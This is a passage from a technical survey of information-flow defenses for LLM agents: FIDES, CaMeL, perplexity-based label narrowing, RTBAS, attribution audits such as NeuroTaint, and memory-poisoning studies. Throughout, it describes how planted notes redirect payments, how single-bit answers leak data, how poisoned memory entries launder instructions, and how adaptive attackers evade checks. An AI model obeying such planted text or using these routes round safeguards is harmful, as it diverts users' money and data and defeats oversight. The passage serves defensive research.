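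A planner can still learn from the structure of data it can't read, such as the number of messages in a channel. In one Slack task, the user asks the agent to find the channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. Costa and colleagues show a planner doing this without reading any channel names or messages. It fetches each channel's messages, counts the variables returned, and passes the name of the right channel as a variable. Anyone who can post messages can change those counts, so outsiders can influence the choice even though the context is labeled trusted.

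### Three e-mail tasks

Costa and colleagues use three tasks to compare what different planners can do safely. They count a tool call as safe if the model generated it using only information from trusted sources. The e-mails in the tasks are untrusted.

The simplest task is to send the user's top three e-mails to somebody as a Slack message. The basic planner has to read them before it can copy them into the message, so its request to send the message comes from an untrusted context. With variables, two calls are enough:

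1. `read_emails(number=3)`, which stores the e-mails as `#read_emails_0`
2. `send_message(to=user, message=#read_emails_0)`

If the user wants a summary of the e-mails instead, some model has to read them. FIDES offers a tool called `query_llm`, which sends a question and the contents of chosen variables to a quarantined model and stores the answer in a new variable:

1. `read_emails(number=3)`
2. `query_llm("Summarize ...", #read_emails_0)`, which stores the summary as `#query_llm_0`
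3. `send_message(to=user, message=#query_llm_0)`

The planning model's context never includes the e-mails or the summary, so a planted instruction can't make the model call a different tool. The instruction can still corrupt the summary, for example by making the quarantined model return an empty text. A stricter policy could also require trusted arguments, but it would then block every summary of outside mail.

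These two tasks are *data independent*, which means that one sequence of tool calls works whatever the e-mails contain. To define this, let S(d) be the set of all sequences of tool calls, each ending in a final reply, that solve the task when the stored data is d. The task is data independent if at least one sequence belongs to S(d) for every possible d:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible d.

Queries to the model don't count as part of the sequence. A call's arguments can be variables, so the same call can send different text each time.

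The third task is to read the top three e-mails and create a calendar event if one of them contains a meeting request. A correct sequence includes a call to `set_event` only if there is a request, so no single sequence is right in both cases and the task is *data dependent*. A quarantined model can check for a request, but FIDES stores its answer in a variable. The planning model must see that answer before it can decide whether to create an event or stop.

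A program written in advance, as in CaMeL, could handle this task with an `if` statement that calls `set_event` when the quarantined model returns yes. The answer would never enter the planning model's context, but the interpreter would still act on it. In both designs, something outside the quarantine has to depend on what a stranger wrote, because the user's request requires it.

### Why a yes or no may be allowed through

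Costa and colleagues handle the third task by limiting how much the planning model can learn. It gives `query_llm` a required output type, such as a Boolean (true or false) or a choice from a fixed list. *Constrained decoding*, a technique that lets a model generate only tokens that fit a given format, enforces the type. The steps are then:

1. `read_emails(number=3)`
2. `query_llm("check for meeting", #read_emails_0, output="bool")`
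3. `inspect(#query_llm_0)`, which shows the planning model `true` or `false`
4. `query_llm("extract event details", #read_emails_0)`, if the answer was true
5. `set_event(#query_llm_1)`

After step 3, the context contains only one bit of untrusted information, which is too little to hold a planted sentence such as "send the files to this address". If the quarantined model returned free text, an attacker could make it pass on that sentence, and the planning model, which has access to the tools, might follow it.

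FIDES adds the output type to the label so that the gate can take it into account. The types are ordered by how much information they can carry:

Boolean ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text.

A true-or-false answer from a public but untrusted e-mail has the label ((untrusted, public), Boolean). It is still untrusted, but a policy can allow it to influence particular sensitive actions while refusing free text from the same source. This is a narrow form of endorsement. When the system combines two values, it joins their types as well as their security labels, so combining a Boolean with free text gives free text.

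The endorsement doesn't make the answer true. An attacker who controls an e-mail can usually decide whether the answer is yes or no, so the policy is only reasonable if both outcomes are acceptable. An unwanted calendar event is only a nuisance, but if the planner checks whether an unfamiliar invoice is genuine and pays on a yes, the attacker only has to control that one bit to get paid. The same applies to a choice from a list. Costa and colleagues suggest letting the quarantined model choose between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an e-mail, but a stranger may be able to trigger any of these actions.

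A series of small answers can also carry a lot of information. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, and a planner that asks about a text letter by letter could reconstruct all of it. Checking each answer separately would not prevent this, so a policy would also need to limit the number of answers.

Restricted types can cause mistakes even without an attacker. In one of Stanley and colleagues' tests of a related system, a quarantined model had to return the sum of the prices on a web page as a number. The website returned an error page, and the model answered $0 because the required type gave it no way to report a problem. Adding an option such as "cannot tell" would avoid this and let through hardly any more information.

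### What FIDES completed on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with the same models and the same three policies as the basic planner.

The tested version didn't include constrained decoding, which the researchers considered unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The context became untrusted whenever the planning model inspected an answer, even a yes or no. The results therefore don't show how many data-dependent tasks typed answers could recover.

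The strict policy also checked only the label of the call, not the labels of its arguments. So FIDES could send money to a recipient that a quarantined model had extracted from an untrusted document, as long as the planning model hadn't read the document. This allows many legitimate tasks but leaves open the weakness that CaMeL was designed to close. FIDES would probably have completed fewer banking tasks if the policy had required a trusted recipient.

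The next table gives the percentage of user tasks that FIDES completed when there was no attack. The last column gives the percentage of tasks in each environment that are data-independent, which is roughly the most that a perfect model could complete under these policies.

| Environment | GPT-4o, gate off | GPT-4o, gate on | o1, gate off | o1, gate on | Data-independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
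| Workspace | 63.5 | 59.0 | 77.5 | 64.5 | 95.0 |
| Travel | 50.0 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 90.0 |
| Banking | 65.0 | 52.5 | 78.8 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 63.8 | 47.6 | 79.0 | 54.3 | 57.1 |

With the gate on, FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's with GPT-4o and about 16 points higher with o1. These averages weight the four environments equally. Weighted by the number of tasks, the advantage with GPT-4o is about 11 points.

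FIDES with GPT-4o completed more tasks than the basic planner in Slack (47.6% against 20.0%), but far fewer in travel (41.0% against 73.0%). Most travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context anyway, so hiding data there makes the task harder and has little benefit. An application with mostly harmless tools may do better with a single label for the whole context.

Hiding data also stopped many attacks without the gate. With the gate off, the basic planner carried out 152 real injections and FIDES carried out 21 (13 in Slack, 7 in banking and 1 in the workspace). With the gate on, FIDES carried out none. The 21 attacks succeeded because, without the gate, nothing stopped the planning model from inspecting an untrusted variable and then continuing as usual.

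### Losses from the policy and from the model

The gated agent can fail because the policy forbids a necessary call or because the model handles the variables badly. Comparing averages with the gate off and on gives a rough estimate of each loss.

| Planner | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, gate off | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, gate off | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES, gate on | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| Basic, gate on | 41.9% | 44.4% |

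With the gate off, no policy can block a call, so the difference between the first two rows comes from the extra work of using variables. It is 23.7 percentage points for GPT-4o and about 6.3 for o1. The paper's introduction gives the loss in utility from hiding and revealing data as "only 6.3%" without naming a model, but that figure is for o1.

Turning on the gate lowers FIDES's score by another 10.6 points with GPT-4o and 16.8 with o1. o1, the better model, loses more because it completes more tasks that the policy then forbids. Most of the total loss comes from the policy with o1 and from the variables with GPT-4o.

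The two kinds of loss overlap somewhat. Costa and colleagues found that the policy directly caused many of GPT-4o's failures, such as those in banking tasks that depend on instructions in an untrusted file. But in one Slack task, the user had already named the channel and the model listed all the channels anyway. This mistake made the context untrusted unnecessarily, and the gate then stopped the task. In other cases GPT-4o mixed up variable names or failed to ask the quarantined model for information it needed. It could use `query_llm` correctly but didn't do so consistently.

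Comparing o1's gated results with the share of data-independent tasks supports the same conclusion. In banking and Slack, o1 came within 3 points of that share, so a better model would gain little unless the policy changed. In the workspace and travel environments, it was 22 to 30 points below, so better models or clearer instructions could improve the results considerably. The figures for single environments are uncertain. With the gate off, GPT-4o's travel and banking results had standard deviations of 10.0 and 10.8 points over five runs.

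A simpler version of the planner shows why the success rate alone can mislead. This *variable-passing* planner hides untrusted data but can neither inspect it nor ask a quarantined model about it. With the gate off, it completed the following percentages of tasks:

| Environment | GPT-4o | o1 | Tasks that need no reading of untrusted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5 | 24.5 | 47.5 |
| Travel | 43.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
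| Banking | 57.4 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| Slack | 38.1 | 17.2 | 19.0 |

Every travel task requires reading some untrusted text, so this planner shouldn't complete any. GPT-4o's 43% came partly from guessing, such as when it recommended the right hotel without seeing the ratings. The planner's instructions were to stop when it needed hidden information, and o1 probably followed them more often, which would explain its lower score. According to the paper's text, variable passing performed well with o1, but the paper's tables don't support this.

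FIDES sometimes succeeded on incomplete evidence too. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change the password if there has been a suspicious transaction. The planning model had the amounts and dates but not the descriptions. It classified a large payment as suspicious, changed the password and passed AgentDojo's test. The gate allowed the change because the decision used only trusted fields, but the hidden description might have shown that the payment was harmless.

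Kolluri and colleagues later extended FIDES with PRUDENTIA, a planner that shows the model the labels and policies so that the model can account for them when it plans.

### One plan or many steps

CaMeL plans everything before it reads any data, so its program must contain a branch for every situation that might arise. This is manageable on AgentDojo, where Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's programs averaged 52 lines of code, 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 conditional branches. Almost 80% of the branches depended only on values the planner could anticipate.

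Later work adapted both CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model never sees the screen. It writes a plan with many yes-or-no checks, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and a quarantined model answers them while the plan runs. The answers select among branches that the planning model wrote in advance. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of each plan went unused in any one run.

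With the extra branches, CaMeL solved 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts, up from 11 without them. The tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark of work in ordinary desktop programs. Many tasks that seem to require constant observation can therefore be done from a plan made in advance, if the plan covers enough possibilities.

FIDES performed about as well as CaMeL on the same 60 tasks. It solved 33.3% in a single attempt and 66.7% within five, compared with 41.7% and 65.0% for CaMeL. But FIDES sends the whole history to the planning model at every step, so it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while CaMeL used 1.88 times as many. Foerster and colleagues left out the security policies in both systems, so these figures compare the two ways of planning, not the effect of enforcing those policies.

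Planning in advance fails when the data determines the task. If the user asks the agent to carry out whatever is on a to-do list, the planning model can't write a branch for every possible item. According to figures that Stanley and colleagues cite, CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, the benchmark with longer and less predictable workflows. They attribute this to CaMeL's inability to revise its plan.

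Their own system, GAAP, allows some revision of the plan. The plan specifies which intermediate results go back to the planning model, and GAAP carries their labels into the next plan. With GPT-5.6 Sol, GAAP performed about as well as an undefended agent on AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn. But it only controls where private data goes and doesn't stop untrusted text from influencing the agent's actions. It could prevent an attacker from learning the user's account number, but not from redirecting a payment that the user has approved in general terms.

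GAAP's failures also show how planning without seeing the data can go wrong. In one task, the plan used a quarantined model to find the most recent e-mail about resetting a TechServices password. The model chose an e-mail from an unsafe sender, and the rest of the plan used it without checking it. A planner that had seen the sender's address might have noticed the problem, but it would also have been exposed to the rest of the e-mail.

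### Coarse and fine labels can be equally expressive

*From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* (Vassena, Russo and colleagues, 2022) proves that a system with a label for each value doesn't necessarily allow more than a system with a single label for everything. The monograph extends their 2019 conference paper.

The paper defines two small programming languages. In the fine-grained language, every value has its own label. In the coarse-grained language, one label covers the whole computation and rises when the computation reads data that is more restricted. The paper gives a method for translating any program in either language into the other. It uses Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that a translated program behaves like the original and that each language's security guarantee can be derived from the other's.

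The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The coarse-grained language needs a way to limit how far a label spreads. A program can then read restricted data inside a separate block without raising the label of the code outside it.
- The fine-grained language needs an operation that deliberately makes labels more restrictive, so that a translated program can imitate the single label of the original.
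- Programs in both languages can look up labels while they run.
- The security guarantee is *termination-insensitive non-interference*. Changing the secret inputs must not change the public outputs, but the guarantee ignores what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes.

Under these conditions, a coarse-grained system can be as precise as a fine-grained one if the programmer divides the work into suitable compartments. It may also be easier to verify, since the security proofs for the fine-grained languages were 43% to 74% longer.

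Vassena and colleagues don't discuss language models, so their result applies to agents only by analogy. A quarantined query in FIDES resembles the separate block, because it reads untrusted data and produces a labeled result without changing the planning context's label. Inspecting the result resembles reading it outside the block, which raises the label. By this comparison, the basic planner does badly mainly because it can't process untrusted data separately, and less because it has only one context label.

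The analogy is limited because the translation works only when every operation in a program is visible and the translator can rearrange it. A language model that reads the bill and the note together has no such operations, so the agent has to separate the two texts before the model reads them.

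## Estimating which inputs influenced an output

Hiding untrusted text keeps the context trusted, but the planning model may then lack information it needs. Another approach lets the model read everything, then narrows the label to the inputs that influenced the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes label propagation through language models as an open problem. The methods below estimate influence to justify a label narrower than the join of all the inputs' labels. In some, the model then generates its output again without the excluded text, which makes a wrong estimate much less dangerous.

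### Searching for a context that suffices

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, wrap a search around an ordinary model call. Several of them later worked on FIDES. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES could use such narrower labels, but they left them out for simplicity. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers the prompt x using the full context C. Call this output y.
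2. The system looks for less restrictive labels. For each candidate label L′, it keeps only the documents whose labels are no more restrictive than L′ and measures how likely y is given those documents.
3. It picks a label for which y is still about as likely and runs the model again on the remaining documents only.
4. It discards y and returns the new output, y′, with the label L′.

To measure how likely y is, Siddiqui and colleagues use *perplexity*. If the model assigns the n tokens of y the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

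perplexity(y) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token, and higher values mean that y was more surprising. A candidate label passes if leaving out documents raises the perplexity by no more than a chosen tolerance λ:

perplexity(y, given the remaining documents) − perplexity(y, given all documents) ≤ λ.

The bill example has only two labels, so the system has one candidate to test, which is the user's request and the bill without the note. Suppose the model first proposed a payment to Alder Energy. The model is about as likely to propose that payment without the note, so the system runs it again on just the user's request and the bill. The model proposes the same payment, which now has a trusted label, and the gate allows it.

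If the note misled the model into naming Birch Services, that name is very unlikely given the bill alone. The candidate fails, the output stays untrusted and the gate denies the payment. The bill then remains unpaid, even though the trusted documents contained enough information to pay it.

Testing every subset of n documents would require up to 2ⁿ tests. The search avoids most of them by testing labels instead of subsets. It starts from the full context's label and looks below a label only if that label has passed. With two labels this takes one test, but if every document has its own label, the worst case is still exponential. The search also assumes that extra documents never make y less likely. Irrelevant text sometimes distracts a model, so the search can miss a suitable label.

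### Why the model has to run again

Perplexity is an average, so one surprising word in a long text can have little effect on it. Suppose the model gives every token of an output a probability of 0.99 when it has read the note. Without the note, the probability of the token for the recipient's name drops to 0.001 and the others don't change. If the output is a tool call of 10 tokens, its perplexity rises from 1.01 to 2.01, far more than the tolerance of 0.2 that Siddiqui and colleagues used in their agent tests. If it is an e-mail of 100 tokens, its perplexity rises only to 1.08, so the search accepts the trusted label although the name came from the note.

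The system discards y, because attaching the trusted label to it would let the wrong name pass the gate. The note was absent when the model produced y′, so y′ can't copy a name from it or follow an instruction in it, even if the search badly misjudged the note's influence. This protection depends on correct labels, but it doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack, because ordinary code assembles the second prompt. If the search is mistaken, y′ may lack information the user needed.

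### Influence through the choice of documents

Excluded text can still affect which documents the system excludes. Suppose the user says "pay the bill unless the account shows that I have already paid it", and an untrusted note from a flatmate says that the bill is settled. The model reads the note and makes no payment. If a stranger then adds a note claiming that the flatmate's payment bounced, the model requests a payment to Alder Energy. The search finds that the user's request and the bill are enough to produce this payment, so the second run produces it with a trusted label. The payment would not have happened without the stranger's note, even though the note was absent from the second run.

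This is an implicit flow, and regeneration doesn't remove it. With two labels, the damage is limited because the model produces every trusted output from the trusted documents alone. The stranger can trigger the payment to Alder Energy but can't redirect it. With more labels, an attacker may be able to influence which of several sets of documents the second run receives, and a choice among n labels can carry up to log₂ n bits. The choice can also reveal secrets, because an observer who sees a public label on an answer learns that the secret documents made little difference to it.

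Siddiqui and colleagues discuss a milder attack, in which someone adds distracting text so that no narrower label passes. The agent then can't use a trusted output, but the attacker gains no control.

Fixing the label in advance closes the channel. If payments always require trusted data, the system can skip the search and run the model on trusted documents only, as Siddiqui and colleagues suggest for cases where the required label is known. In the bill example, this is the fresh context described earlier. The search is more useful when nobody knows yet how the output will be used, as with an answer that the system stores for reuse or an e-mail that somebody may forward.

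### How often the search found the right label

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the search on 2023 Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. For their agent test, they wrote 40 conversations by hand in which a search tool returns documents of different trust levels. In 20 of them, the trusted material is enough to answer, so a perfect method would narrow the label. The search did so in 17 of the 20 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. Asking the model which documents it had used worked in 9 with the smaller model and 16 with the larger one.

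The abstract reports a more permissive label than "the baseline" in over 85% of cases. This is easy to misread, because the baseline it names is asking the model, whereas the 85% and 95% in the results measure improvement over the label of the full context.

The search did worse on a larger set of 3,465 questions about pairs of real and fake news articles. A narrower label was possible for 647 questions, and the search found it for 57% of them with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one. Of the labels it narrowed, 23% with the smaller model and 19% with the larger one left out a source that the answer needed. Regenerating the answers keeps these labels accurate, but the new answers may be incomplete. The best tolerance also differed between datasets, so a designer would have to tune it for each application. None of these tests measured attack success.

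### RTBAS: predict, mask and ask

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the search with a prediction. The system divides the agent's history into labeled regions, and a *screener* predicts which regions the next step depends on. The system joins the labels of those regions and masks any region whose label is more restrictive than the joined label before the model writes its tool call. If the joined label doesn't satisfy the tool's policy, the system asks the user to confirm the call.

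The researchers built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the history and lists the relevant regions. The other uses a model's *attention scores*, which indicate how strongly each output token depends on each input token. Because GPT-4o's internals are not public, the researchers had it write a preliminary message and computed the scores for that message with Phi-3-Mini, a small open model. A small neural network then classified each region as relevant or not. It was right 81% of the time on test data, but its training data came from 40 AgentDojo cases, so its results on AgentDojo may not carry over to other tasks.

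In the bill example, a good screener marks only the request and the bill as relevant. The system masks the note and pays Alder Energy without asking the user. If the note's author gets the screener to mark the note as relevant too, the model sees it and may request a payment to Birch Services. The joined label is now untrusted, so the system asks the user before paying. As in the method of Siddiqui and colleagues, the screener's mistake doesn't give untrusted text a trusted label, but only the user can then stop the wrong payment.

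If the bill itself arrives by e-mail, the screener correctly marks the e-mail as relevant, so the joined label is untrusted. When masking by label with only two levels of trust, the system then unmasks everything untrusted, including the note. A finer lattice with a separate label for each sender could distinguish the e-mail from the note.

Zhong and colleagues tested the design with GPT-4o on the 629 attack cases of the original AgentDojo. They labeled text from outside parties as untrusted and required a trusted label for tools with significant side effects. They skipped every call that would have needed confirmation rather than simulate the user's answers. The system stopped every attack that violated the policy. In one workspace case, however, the planted instruction was in text written by the user, which was labeled trusted, so the system didn't track it.

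Compared with an undefended agent under the same attacks, the agent's utility was less than 1% lower with the model as screener and 3% lower with attention scores. Without attacks, it was 10% and 7.4% lower. The abstract reports only the small loss under attack, although an agent spends most of its time on tasks that nobody is attacking. Utility in Slack fell to 22% with the model screener and 33% with attention scores, because many Slack tasks act on the contents of untrusted websites. Users would recover some of this loss by approving the calls those tasks require.

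A separate test counted unnecessary questions about private data in 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks. Asking before every call was unnecessary in 11 tasks. The model screener reduced this to 3 and the attention screener to 6, but each screener also failed to ask in 4 tasks where the call needed private data. These counts follow the paper's results table, which uses "false positive" and "false negative" in the opposite sense to the definitions in its text. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, both screeners roughly doubled the time, tokens and price of a run.

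### Judging the call the model already made

Several newer methods estimate influence but then execute the original call. This keeps details that masking might remove, but nothing guarantees that the excluded text had no effect.

A common estimate is *leave-one-out* attribution. The system removes one passage s and measures how much less likely the output becomes:

influence(s) = log p(y, given all inputs) − log p(y, given all inputs except s).

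*CausalArmor* (2026) uses this measure to look for untrusted passages that override the user's request, and activates a defense only when it finds one. In the bill example, removing the note would make a payment to Birch Services much less likely, which shows that the note influenced the agent.

Removing one passage at a time can fail when two passages have the same effect. If a stranger sends two transfers with the same note, the model still names Birch Services when either note is removed, so neither note appears to have any influence. *Shapley values* avoid this by averaging a passage's effect over every order in which the passages could be added. If either note is enough by itself, each gets half the credit. The number of tests needed to compute these values exactly grows exponentially with the number of passages, so practical systems approximate them. The search by Siddiqui and colleagues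 avoids the problem of passages with the same effect by removing all the untrusted documents at once.

*GIF* (2026) instead slightly changes the numerical representation of a passage and measures how far the model's output probabilities shift. A policy can then compare this measure of influence with a threshold. For payments, a threshold has the same weakness as yes-or-no answers in FIDES, because one bit of information can be enough to redirect the money.

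*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the untrusted text instead of removing it. When the agent proposes a tool call, the system copies the history, keeping the past actions but weakening the wording of the tool results. It turns commands and code-like structures into plain descriptions and removes claims that an action is necessary. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text recommends sending it. The agent then chooses its next step again, using this copy. If it proposes the same call, the system executes the original. If only the arguments differ, another model checks whether the original call still fits the user's task.

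This works best against notes that contain instructions. If the note says "send the electricity payment to Birch Services", weakening the wording may make the agent choose Alder Energy again. But the rewriting is designed to preserve facts such as names and amounts. A note that only lists Birch Services as the recipient would hardly change, so the agent could make the same mistake in both runs. Even when the runs differ, the judge sees only the user's task, the proposed call and the alternatives. The task doesn't name a recipient, so the judge has little basis for choosing between the two companies.

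In tests with four kinds of fixed attack and four models, no attack succeeded, and the agent's utility without attacks fell by about 3%. Token use about doubled. The tests excluded 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases. Some of these attacks only change what the agent writes, without a tool call. In the other cases, the user explicitly lets untrusted text determine the action, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list that outsiders can edit.

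### NeuroTaint: an audit of finished runs

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution to investigate what an agent has already done. Its tool, NeuroTaint, builds a graph of the sources, tool calls and memory operations in the agent's log, then checks whether text from an untrusted source influenced each sensitive action. It also saves labels with memory entries, so it can follow text from one session to another. NeuroTaint can't block a call as it happens.

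For each sensitive action, NeuroTaint first looks for signs of the source text in the call's arguments:

- a unique marker that the tool added to the source when the agent read it;
- a sufficiently long sequence of characters in common;
- a similar meaning, according to a model that represents texts as vectors;
- a similar meaning in one part of a long source.

If none of these checks finds a match, a language model receives a description of the same run with the source replaced by neutral text and predicts whether the agent would still have made the call. This can detect influence that leaves no copied words, but it relies on one model's prediction of another model's behavior, which may be wrong.

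If the agent paid Birch Services, the audit would probably find the name in the note, but it would report the connection only after the money had gone. If the agent paid Alder Energy, the audit should find that the note didn't influence the payment. But both texts concern the electricity bill, so a payment reference such as "December electricity" could resemble the note enough to cause a false alarm.

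Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on their own benchmark, TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of them, the untrusted source is meant to influence the sensitive action. NeuroTaint flagged 203 scenarios, 187 of them correctly, which gives a precision of 0.921 (187 of 203) and a recall of 0.935 (187 of 200). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for an adapted version of FIDES.

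| Type of scenario | Scenarios | NeuroTaint errors | Adapted FIDES errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence through exact or nearly exact copying | 60 | 0 missed | 15 missed |
| Influence through repeated rewording | 42 | 7 missed | 11 missed |
| Influence across sessions or agents | 30 | 2 missed | 25 missed |
| Influence on the decision, with no copied text | 40 | 3 missed | 23 missed |
| Other influence | 28 | 1 missed | 18 missed |
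| No influence, but a similar topic | 14 | 14 false alarms | 9 false alarms |
| No influence, and the model could know the content already | 6 | 1 false alarm | 3 false alarms |
| Other scenarios without influence | 180 | 1 false alarm | 94 false alarms |

Most of the 13 misses occurred because rewording had weakened the resemblance between the source and the call. Of the 16 false alarms, 14 came from scenarios in which the source and the action merely shared a topic, and NeuroTaint flagged every such scenario. If these scenarios made up half of the 200 uninfluenced ones instead of 7%, and the other error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 0.65. Agents often read several texts about the same bill, meeting or customer, so the benchmark may understate how often NeuroTaint would raise false alarms in practice.

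TaintBench's labels also record what its designers intended, not what happened inside the model. NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547 when the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 instead of GPT-4.1-mini. Cai and colleagues attribute such drops partly to stronger models resisting the attack before reaching the sensitive action, but TaintBench still labels those scenarios as influenced.

The audit added an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution. The queries that asked a model to predict the agent's behavior used an average of 457 tokens, among those with token records. This overhead would be small enough for routine reviews of an agent's logs.

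### Whether the comparison with FIDES is fair

FIDES controls an agent while it runs, so Cai and colleagues had to turn it into a detector. Their version flags a scenario when it finds a known path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool. It leaves out the hidden variables and quarantined queries that distinguish FIDES from the basic planner.

The adapted version's F1 of 0.522 is suspiciously low, since a detector that flagged every scenario would score 0.667 (precision 0.5, recall 1). The adapted version flagged nothing in four frameworks (Google ADK, AgentScope, browser-use and Skyvern), which account for 40 of its 92 misses. This suggests that its rules didn't match the tools in those frameworks. Without those four frameworks, its F1 would be 0.578.

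Many of the other misses also come from the adaptation. The original design's labels would cover a decision that copies no words from the source, and they should carry over to a later session if the storage keeps them. A faithful implementation of that design would probably miss far fewer scenarios but raise many false alarms, because its labels record possible influence, while NeuroTaint tries to detect actual influence.

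The two detectors scored almost the same on two established benchmarks, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. The large difference appeared only on TaintBench. The comparison shows that a path rule is a poor way to find out what influenced a finished run, but it gives little evidence of how well FIDES protects a running agent.

### Missed and imagined influence

If a gate relies on attribution and executes the original call, missing the note's influence sends the money to Birch Services, while falsely detecting influence blocks the payment to Alder Energy. Changing the threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely.

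For example, Cai and colleagues had a second model review the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint flagged and decide which actions were unsafe. GPT-4.1-mini dismissed all 16 false alarms but also 61 of the 187 correct findings. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed the same false alarms and only 8 correct findings, so a better judge can reduce this trade-off without eliminating it.

Fixed tests understate the number of missed influences, because an attacker can look for text that the method misjudges. In tests by He and colleagues, simulated attackers had full knowledge of the defense and the user's task, and improved their attacks by observing the agent's responses. The attack success rate against the researchers' method rose from 0% to 6.6% with Gemini 2.5. Rates against other defenses that had done well against fixed attacks were between 29.5% and 82.0%. The researchers say their method has no provable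 guarantee, since the model still reads the untrusted text when it plans.

Even a low miss rate offers limited protection if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose a gate missed 6.5% of influenced calls, as NeuroTaint did on TaintBench, and each attempt was independent. An attacker who successfully steered the model ten times would have about a 49% chance (1 − 0.935¹⁰) of getting at least one payment past the gate.

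## Provenance stored with each memory entry

Most of the labels described so far last for a single session. Many agents also have *persistent memory*, a store of facts and summaries that they write in one session and read in later ones. When a session ends, the program discards the context and its label but keeps the memory entries. If the store doesn't keep labels, an entry from a stranger looks the same in the next session as one from the user.

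### How a summary loses its origin

Suppose in December the user asks the agent to look through the account and remember anything useful. The agent reads the stranger's note and saves "Electricity payments go to Birch Services" to memory. In January, the user asks the agent to pay the new bill. The new context starts out trusted, and the agent retrieves its saved sentence and pays Birch Services. The note never enters the January context, so a gate that labels only what the agent reads from outside during that session finds nothing untrusted.

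Ouyang and Hou call this laundering. A digital signature doesn't prevent it, because the signature proves that the agent wrote the entry but not what the agent had read. Searching for the stranger's wording may not help either, since the model may have paraphrased it.

The labels in FIDES, the system by Costa and colleagues, would cover this case only if the memory store kept them, but Ouyang and Hou point out that these labels do not persist after a run ends.

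*Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a single untrusted tool result, such as a crafted e-mail, plants a memory entry that stays inactive until the user discusses a sensitive topic such as finance. *PerMIT* (2026), a paper on protecting agent memory, cites evidence that memory shared between users can contaminate their sessions even without an attacker.

Checking each entry for suspicious content when the agent saves it misses some harmful records. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested such checks on 1,227 cases with ten model families. The checks stopped much of the corruption from single bad records. They didn't reliably stop records that are harmless alone but mislead the agent in combination, or records that take effect only in a particular situation. An origin label can mark these records too, because it doesn't depend on their content.

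### Withholding recall

The simplest defense is to stop the agent from reading its memory. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested this defense in a four-session experiment. In the first session, the user asks the agent to find compliance rules in a document collection and save them. One document is a fake memorandum requiring the agent to forward all outgoing e-mail to an external auditor, whose address belongs to the attacker. The program then deletes the conversation. After two unrelated sessions, the user asks the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project status e-mail. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the attacker an e-mail.

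Leong tried six defenses on nine open models, with 40 runs for each combination. Two filter only the user's message, so they don't check the memorandum. Two others filter retrieved documents, but their small models never flagged it. The fifth adds security warnings to the system prompt. On the seven models whose behavior Leong could reproduce, the attack still succeeded in every run with each of these five defenses.

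The sixth, Memory Sandbox, removes the tool that reads memory. The agent can still save entries and list their names but can't read their contents. The attack never succeeded on the same seven models.

However, the original memorandum was still in the document collection, and some other models went back to it. With Memory Sandbox in place, the attack succeeded in 39 of 40 runs on Mistral Large 3, 22 on GPT-OSS-120B and 13 on GLM-5. In a separate test, GPT-5.1 leaked the e-mail in 74 of 99 runs without the recall tool, but in none of 285 runs when Leong also removed the document search. These runs predate a repair to the experiment's memory tool, so the exact rates are uncertain. A label on the document would cover both routes, since its text would be untrusted whether the agent read it directly or through memory.

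The defense also removes the benefit of having a memory. Leong tested whether the agent still attempted an e-mail that required no stored information, but did not test its performance on tasks that need recall. In a small simulation by Ouyang and Hou, an agent without recall completed none of four harmless workflows.

A milder version, which Leong tested on three models, keeps recall but strips forwarding instructions and any e-mail address the user hasn't mentioned in the current message. It stopped the attack on all three, although an attacker could get past the filter by disguising an address. In the bill example, a similar filter for account numbers would remove both Alder Energy's number and Birch Services', because it ignores where an entry came from.

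Leong's experiment also shows why a stored instruction can go unnoticed. GPT-5.4 saved the attacker's rule in all 40 runs. It leaked nothing when the user asked only for a draft, but it leaked in 20 of 20 runs when the user supplied the content and asked it to send the e-mail. The drafting runs were harmless only because the agent sent nothing. An operator could therefore see months of harmless behavior and wrongly conclude that the memory contained no malicious instructions.

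### Reducing the agent's powers after it reads tainted files

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) propose a less drastic restriction. They study planted text that makes an agent save the text to a file and pass it on to other agents. Many agent frameworks automatically load certain files into the context, some on a timer. In tests of three frameworks, a single message spread through a chain of three agents with no further human action.

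Their defense, RTW-A, is designed to break a sequence of three events:

tainted write → exposed read → high-risk action.

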